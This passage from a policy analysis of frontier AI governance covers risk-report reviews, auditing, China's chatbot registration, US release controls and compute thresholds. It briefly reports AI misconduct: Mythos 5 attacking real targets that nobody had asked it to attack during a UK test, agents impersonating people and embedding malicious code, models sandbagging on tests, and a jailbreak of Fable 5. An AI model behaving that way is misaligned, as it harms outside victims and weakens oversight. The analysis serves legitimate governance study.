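| 5 November | AI automating research, as of mid-July | The private report and extensive other non-public data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had seen only the evidence in that report. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including results from METR's own tests.

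The October review shows more clearly what a reviewer can learn from documents alone. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report. It gave them enough information to judge whether the argument supported its conclusion, and they called the argument "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also compared the internal and public versions, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

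But the reviewers could not check the report against Anthropic's raw records, and they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it did neither. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and that reason will stop applying as the models improve. The review also appeared three months after the date it assessed.

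With deeper access, METR reached a more troubling conclusion in November, though about a different risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have passed the point meant to give early warning. The public cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted.

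### Examining the developer as well

Defenders of testing can fairly answer that the summer's tests found real problems. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reproduces a statement from Irregular, a firm that builds AI evaluations, saying that the findings "only further" demonstrated the need for rigorous testing. Irregular has a commercial interest because it sells such tests, and better containment would have protected some outsiders from attack. Still, without the tests, developers would know less about how readily Mythos 5 comes to treat real victims as imaginary.

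Many of the other weaknesses come from expecting a test of a single model to show too much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the whole developer, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The auditors would see confidential information and check the company's claims against it. Their conclusions would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, so an audit would not remain valid after the version of the model it described had been replaced.

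Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company says. At the second, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. They also want new ways of paying auditors and a body to supervise them.

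Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already taken part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A team with such access can question staff and notice problems long before a launch, but it must stay independent enough to report them.

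Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that enthusiasm for auditing has outpaced the science. No one has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Auditors can verify that a company followed its procedure, but that has limited value if nobody knows whether the procedure works. This is a strong objection to treating an audit as a certificate of safety, but a much weaker one to auditing a company's security, where the standards are older and the questions more ordinary.

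Checks on those questions can begin before training ends. Developers save intermediate versions of a model as they train it and can test each one. Anthropic already reviews models before its own staff use them. Early on, inspectors can check whether the test environment is really sealed, who reads the logs and who can stop a run, without having to decide whether the finished model will be safe to sell. An inspector who checked the test environment in January 2026 might have found the connection that let an early version of Opus 4.6 onto the internet.

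## What happened when governments controlled releases

METR can tell a developer that its safety argument is weak, but it cannot stop a release. The Chinese and US governments have both controlled releases. Since August 2023, China has decided which chatbots its public may use. In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, and officials then persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model.

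### How a Chinese chatbot gets registered

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) came into force on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model or use one internally without registering it. Under Article 17, which sets the heaviest duties, public services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms, according to the translation hosted by CYRILLA, a database of digital law. Officials have read that phrase broadly enough to include almost any public chatbot.

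In practice, registration works roughly like this:

1. The developer checks its training data and tests its model against an official standard, or hires someone else to do so.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents, tries out the service and forwards the application to Beijing.
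4. The national office makes its own checks. It then adds the service to a public register or leaves the developer to fix the problems and try again.

An app that merely connects to a registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

Chinese law calls registration a filing, but a company that launches a public chatbot without being registered risks an order to shut the service down. This supports Loesel's description of the scheme as a licence.

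The Measures set no deadline for a decision. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that a Hangzhou company had failed its first review without learning exactly why. The company asked others what to change and passed on its second attempt. The process took months.

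The regulator counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and 346 by 31 March 2025, and the total is certainly higher now. Registration evidently doesn't prevent a large industry, but the register doesn't show how many applicants failed or gave up.

### What the Chinese tests measure

The detailed tests come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a standard from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. It lists 31 risks and sets pass marks, which is more than any Western government has done for a frontier model.

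| What the developer tests | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
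| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The questions in the last test cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

Eight of the 31 risks are listed under "core socialist values". Three of these are plainly political: subverting the state, harming its security or image, and encouraging separatism. American companies also try to filter out most of the others, such as terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. Another nine risks concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing (such as copyright infringement), harm to individuals' rights (such as privacy), and inaccurate or unreliable answers.

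None of the 31 covers helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The standard includes instructions for developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for AI being used to make malware and weapons, but no tests for any of this. The official reviews seem to focus more on politics than the written list does. According to the Financial Times, many of the officials' questions concerned political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping.

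The pass marks also suit tests for offensive content much better than tests for dangerous abilities. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable if those answers are insults but is far too lenient if they are instructions for making a pathogen.

By 2026 China had given the system a firmer legal basis without changing its focus much. A national standard with broadly the same tests took effect in November 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and calls for closer monitoring of its risks. Chinese experts are now asking for broader tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report for the World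 Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. It does not speak for any government, and China's compulsory tests still include no such testing for dangerous capabilities.

### The American sequence

The United States had no registration system in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos on its own initiative. Over the next four months, the government went from having no formal role in releases to influencing when two companies could sell their best models.

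| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to both models; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts named partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
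| 30 June | The department withdraws its restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | The White House announces that its testing framework is complete, but does not publish it |
| 30 October | The government refuses to release the framework under freedom-of-information law |

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals only with hacking ability. It told officials to develop classified tests and had the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could give the government access for up to 30 days.

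The 30 days come before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, though news reports usually describe them as 30 days before release. The order sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with those partners before the public gets it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation.

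Under the order's licensing clause, nothing "in this section" authorises officials to require a licence or clearance before release. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### What the June letter prohibited

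The 12 June action is most accurately described as a licence requirement, though some accounts call it a ban on the models and others a ban on foreigners. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos or Fable, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not cover American citizens or lawful permanent residents, so Anthropic could keep serving them without a licence.

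Anthropic could not tell which of its users the directive covered. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed at roughly 90 minutes.

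The government may have wanted this result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models. It cites an Axios report in which an official said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences. That is good evidence of the aim, but it doesn't change the legal scope of the letter, under which a company that checked its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans.

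The two sides also disagree about what prompted the letter. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

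Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported testing eight other models, some much weaker, on the same tasks and finding that all eight could produce the one attack demonstration from the Amazon research. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government has not published its own assessment, so the public has detailed evidence from only one side.

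The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the controls on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

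### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had received no export-control letter, but two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first such request the government had made before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to about 20 government-approved companies. It had been previewing the model to officials for a month and had not expected such tight limits, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported.

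OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It complied with the request because it thought that was the quickest way to a full release. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it further.

Officials were meanwhile writing the framework that the June order had called for. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, they finished on time. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, then sued to see the framework. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government found 60 pages of records, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, and withheld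 all of them.

One of the exemptions the government claimed for the framework protects classified information. Another protects internal government discussions, which is a strange exemption to claim for a finished policy that companies are supposed to follow. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the framework but most open-source developers have not.

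### Is this licensing?

The administration says companies do not need its permission to release models. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official also said that the June order barred mandatory licensing, which overstates the order's clause on licensing.

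Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave Congress a different impression in July. Asked what would make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). Companies would find it difficult to refuse a request from a government that had just taken a competitor's product off the market.

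Critics on the left and the right have reached similar conclusions. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government, without explicit authority from Congress, now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party, but it accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

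When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, predicted that it would turn into compulsory approval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he objected that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to pass.

Lawyers have mostly examined the narrower question of whether the export-control statute allowed the June letter. It did only if the model is a technology that the law covers, using it over the internet counts as exporting or releasing it, and the provisions that the department cited extend to every foreigner in the world.

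The weights probably meet the first condition, since anyone who has them has the model. The second is much harder to meet because customers send questions and get answers without ever receiving the weights. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

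The government could reply that foreign developers can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own models on the answers, so access may eventually give away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as releasing the code.

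One of the two provisions cited for the third condition concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, so it is an odd basis for cutting off a Canadian accountant. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and seems to support the government's case better.

Few of these lawyers say that the letter had no legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the text. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with access to the letter, calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the restrictions a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

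Even if the letter was lawful, it supports only a licence for foreign access. Neither side has cited a statute that lets the government approve a model's release to Americans. In the summer of 2026, the United States therefore had informal approval for at least two companies, based on a legal power that did not fully cover it and on the companies' wish to avoid a fight. This was less orderly than a licensing system, in which applicants normally fill in a form and have a standard to meet.

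### Speed, criteria and appeal

The American government was much faster than the Chinese one. It restricted Anthropic's models three days after release and lifted the last controls 18 days later. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release in addition to the month of previews, so OpenAI dealt with officials for about six weeks, longer than the 30 days in the order. Sam Altman expected the next review to go "much smoother" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), and it should, since neither side had been through one before.

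China has been more open than the United States about its criteria. Developers there can read the pass marks before they start training, though the Hangzhou company's experience suggests that officials also apply unpublished standards. American developers had no published pass mark in June, and if one exists now, it isn't public. The US government also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

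Keeping the hacking tests secret is reasonable, because publishing them would help developers train for the tests and might give attackers ideas. Those risks do not justify hiding which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts or who makes the decision.

Neither country gives developers much chance to appeal. A Chinese developer that fails can revise its model and reapply, but suing the regulator is hardly realistic. In the United States, the export-control statute exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Spencer Fane found no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal in the letter that lifted the restrictions. Other departments also had little chance to object because, according to Kessler, such letters don't need the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that licence applications do.

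### Favouritism

Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over the company's refusal to allow certain military uses of Claude. The June letter looked a lot like punishment, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated when it arrived and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that theory, because OpenAI was not feuding with anyone in the administration. Still, OpenAI negotiated before its launch, while Anthropic lost a product that customers were already using. Officials could say that Anthropic refused to cooperate and OpenAI did not. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether this explains the different treatment.

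The Center for American Progress worries about worse abuses, such as officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect as long as the list of trusted partners stays secret. In China, the political preference is openly part of the test.

### Did the controls make anyone safer?

If Anthropic's account of its tests is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep the reported technique from attackers, because they could have used an older model. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) adds that such a restriction may push users towards foreign or open-weight models that no American authority can monitor or switch off. It proposes that, before restricting a model, officials show that the dangerous ability isn't already available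 elsewhere. That rule is sensible for a jailbreak but would be too strict for a model that makes an existing attack much cheaper.

The best argument for the restrictions is that they gave defenders time to fix serious flaws in government systems. If defenders used those 18 days to do so, the delay may have been worthwhile even if the jailbreak was trivial, but no public record shows what they fixed. The restrictions did lead to Anthropic's new filter, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during its talks with officials, but he did not specify any.

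The review also missed a more serious problem. In June, officials worried about people misusing Mythos 5. In late July, during the UK AISI test, the model attacked real targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The incident shows that a clearance covers little when examiners are looking for one particular fault, though it doesn't prove that the June clearance was wrong, because the testers had switched off some safeguards.

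The Chinese and American systems were not trials of the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. China's mostly checks what a chatbot says, which an official can judge by reading the answers. American officials dealt with hacking ability, but they improvised, and the public record covers only a few weeks and two companies. Neither country had a statute setting out what makes a model too dangerous to release, or an independent body to apply it.

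The faults of these controls are a poor guide to how a well-designed system would perform, but they are a fair warning of how governments act when they can control releases before they have rules for doing so. The safety benefit is even harder to judge, because nobody knows what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. The government could reduce the uncertainty by publishing CAISI's results and a list of the changes it asked OpenAI to make.

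## Which models should the rules cover?

The letter that took Fable 5 off the market in June named the models it restricted, but a general law has to describe models that nobody has built yet. The description must be clear enough for a developer to tell whether its next model will be covered. Legislators and officials have six main ways to do this.

| Test | What it measures | When anyone can know | How a developer could avoid it |
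|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Roughly before training, more exactly afterwards | Use more efficient methods, or shift computing to stages that don't count |
| Tested capability | What the model can do | Once there is a model to test | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to underperform |
| Training cost | Money spent on computing | Roughly before training | Value its own chips cheaply, or leave out experiments |
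| Developer's revenue | The size of the business | At the end of the financial year | Put off selling anything |
| Number of users | How far a model's faults could spread | After release | Keep the model in-house or give it to a few partners |
| Official designation | Whatever officials take into account | When they decide | Keep quiet about what the model can do |

Revenue is easy to check but has little to do with how dangerous a model is. SB 53 uses a revenue threshold to spare small companies, and it counts affiliates' revenue so that a large company can't avoid the rules by using a small subsidiary. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would still avoid the law's main duties. A few months before the law passed, Bommasani and colleagues had advised California that thresholds based on the developer were generally undesirable.

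A rule based on user numbers would not have covered Mythos 5, which had few users because Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release. Counting users works better for harms that grow with the audience, such as manipulation. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the European Commission that recommends it for such harms. The EU already regulates online services by size, and in August 2026 it put ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules, according to Digital Journal's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Those rules are separate from the AI Act and apply to the service, whichever model it uses.

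A cost threshold has the advantage that a fixed sum buys more computing each year, so the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold rises automatically. But developers have some choice over which expenses to count. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of just under $6 million covered only the final training run of its V3 model and left out the earlier research. To address this, a Michigan bill would cover developers that spend more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on all their models in a year, according to CSIS.

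### The thresholds side by side

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^23 operations, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | In use, but not binding |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | In force |
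| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations; the main duties also require $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | A classified test of hacking ability | In force; the pass mark is secret |

New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same criteria as SB 53, CSIS reports.

European law uses training compute only as a shortcut for judging a model's capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A developer can contest this, but bears the burden of proof under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Safeguards don't count as an argument under the guidelines, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs supervision.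 The developer must meet the top-tier duties while the Commission considers its case.

The guide figure of 10^23 operations is even looser. The Commission based it on eight models with roughly a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times the guide figure.

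### Working out the number

For a standard language model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To make its prediction for each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Two models from 2024 illustrate the calculation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

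6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU's systemic-risk line, but well under half of the American one.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

V3's training compute is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place V3 over the EU threshold. The Commission recommends the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, and V3 is not a dense model.

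A developer can also estimate the number of operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, Nvidia H100 chips running for a combined 370,000 hours at half their top speed perform about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

Deciding which computing to count is harder. The Commission counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training data, including data the developer discarded, toward the 10^25 threshold. It does not count safety tests or failed experiments. It also accepts estimates within 30 percent, so a developer that honestly reported 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold.

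According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's responsibilities only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train AI models, has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not rule out. Its list stops around mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models above 10^23 operations in May 2025.

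A more recent CSIS count, based on Epoch AI's data, found three models above 10^26 as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On that count, SB 53's main duties would apply only to xAI and OpenAI, but this is doubtful because Epoch AI's own list of 33 models puts GPT-4.5 below 10^26, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above it, at 1.5 × 10^26. Neither count includes the leading models of late 2026, which are very probably over 10^26 too.

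The counts disagree because developers of closed models rarely publish their parameters or tokens. Epoch AI often has to estimate training compute from a model's benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute usually score better. Its estimates for models whose compute was known were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model over the EU line. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they get some of their performance from extra computing while answering. Eight of the 33 models have no figure, only a judgment that they are probably over the line.

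The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is also speculative. Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the American threshold. Epoch AI warns that records marked "speculative" in its wider database may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, so a figure listed as 10^25 could be anything from 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. A complete official list would be much better, and Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish one for models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

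The number of models above the thresholds will grow quickly if the thresholds stay where they are. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the research organisation GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

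The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from just 12 developers. That fits the expectations of the people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A regulator can probably cope with several models from a company it already knows, so the number of companies matters more than the number of models. The burden becomes a real problem if many more companies cross the line with models that are no longer near the frontier.

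### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Compute's great advantage is that a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before the model exists and can do anything dangerous, because it must reserve chips months ahead. Bommasani and colleagues add that compute can be measured fairly authoritatively, and that data-centre operators may be able to check it. Even so, they conclude that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as an easy first filter to pick out developers for closer examination.

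If a first filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money until someone takes a closer look, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never get a closer look. The objections to using compute as the filter are therefore most serious where they suggest that it would miss dangerous models.

Better algorithms let developers train stronger models with less compute. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although V3 took less than a tenth of the compute to train. The EU presumes that Llama 3.1 405B poses a systemic risk but does not presume this of V3. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later.

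Over time, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier and misses small models that can do everything the large models of 2023 could. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second. Which problem matters more depends on what the rule is for. The EU defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as they improve. But if the concern is that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the release of a better model doesn't make it any less dangerous.

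In **distillation**, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute that trained the teacher. A company could therefore use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a teacher, keep it in-house, and sell a student trained with 5 × 10^24.

The rules might still cover the teacher model, though. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product the company provides to others, and a teacher arguably fits that description. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they never release. This narrows the gap for in-house models, except perhaps those used only for research.

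An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing. CSIS thinks that DeepSeek's R1 prompted the clause, and that legislators dropped it because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models. R1 itself was a full-sized model built on V3, so the clause might not have covered it.

**Computing spent in use.** A reasoning model can work on a problem at length before it answers. If a model the size of V3 generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about 7 × 10^15 operations, or roughly two billionths of what its training took. A developer could allow a hundred times as much reasoning and get better answers to hard questions without changing the training figure. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold includes computing spent in use, but still considers the thresholds a useful way to screen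 models during training. The thresholds in Europe and California do include the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, so they cover part of the computing behind reasoning models.

*Beyond Training* also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below the compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing models. European rules address some of these by requiring developers who build on existing weights to count the compute that went into them.

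The largest developers gain little from this, because their best models are likely to cross every compute threshold in force. The models these thresholds miss come mostly from companies that reproduce last year's abilities with less compute. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to identify frontier developers, but it is a poor test of which models are safe enough to ignore. It would make sense for regulators to set a low compute threshold that triggers only notification and testing, then use the test results to decide which developers bear the expensive duties. The EU instead imposes all its top-tier duties at 10^25 FLOP and leaves developers to argue for an exemption.

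### Designation and the 2023 number

The European Commission can designate a model as top-tier even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which lets the EU cover models that the threshold misses. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users. A model like DeepSeek-V3 was an obvious candidate when it came out. Designation works only if officials notice such a model in time, which for an open-weight model means before release.

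A draft of California's SB 53 took a slower approach. The attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers seemed to pose a catastrophic risk, but only a new law could have brought them under the rules. CSIS calls this more democratic, which is fair, but the models in question could easily be obsolete by the time the legislature acted.

In the United States, the NSA's director designates models under Executive Order 14409. The order lets developers ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies. Because the test is secret, they can't plan around it as they could with a compute threshold. The test also covers only hacking, so a model excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify.

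Designation would matter less if the EU kept its compute threshold up to date. In Epoch AI's central projection, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews.

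France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission prioritised a review for 2026 but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April it had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The version of the Act in force from 27 July, days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models, still had the threshold that negotiators chose in 2023.

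## Can governments enforce the rules?

To enforce a developer's legal duty once its model crosses a threshold, an authority needs the legal power to act, a way to find out what happened inside the company, and staff who understand what they find. Penalties must be large enough to matter and enforceable against companies based abroad. Politicians must also be willing to use them, sometimes against companies that their countries' economies depend on. The table compares the three instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

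| What enforcement needs | Testing or approval before release (United States) | Risk-tiered law (EU and American states) | Voluntary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
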